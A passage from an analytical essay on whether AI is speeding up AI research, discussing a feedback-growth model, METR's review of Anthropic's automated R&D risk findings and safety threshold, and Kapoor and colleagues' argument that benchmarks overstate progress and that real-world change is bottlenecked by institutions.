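Another possibility is that Anthropic sped up only once, as OpenAI did in 2024, when, as nostalgebraist points out, coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. The index behaves like a logarithm, so its slope corresponds to the growth rate, which is gX^(φ − 1) in the feedback model. A single doubling of the slope could mean that φ is above 1, in which case the slope will keep rising, or that g rose once and φ is still 1, in which case the slope will settle at the new level. One year of data from one company isn't yet enough to tell which is true.

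Cotra notes that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI doubles the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

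### From faster research to faster change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously enough to be building tests for it. But they think most existing tests measure the wrong thing, because they consist of tasks whose results are easy to check. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and its performance on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research projects, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

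This matters for METR's finding because much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. If choosing what to study and recognising an important result remain human work, they are the slow tenth in Thorstad's formula. However, a company can benefit from AI that can't write a good paper. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, and METR's estimate, if correct, already includes any slowdown from the open-ended parts.

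Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish the speed of AI research from the speed at which it changes anything else, which they expect to depend on people and organisations. For example, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a new drug takes five years to discover and seven to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, patients would still wait seven years instead of twelve, a 1.7-fold improvement. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how trials could safely be shortened, but regulators would have to agree to the changes and hospitals would have to adopt them, and neither step follows an exponential trend.
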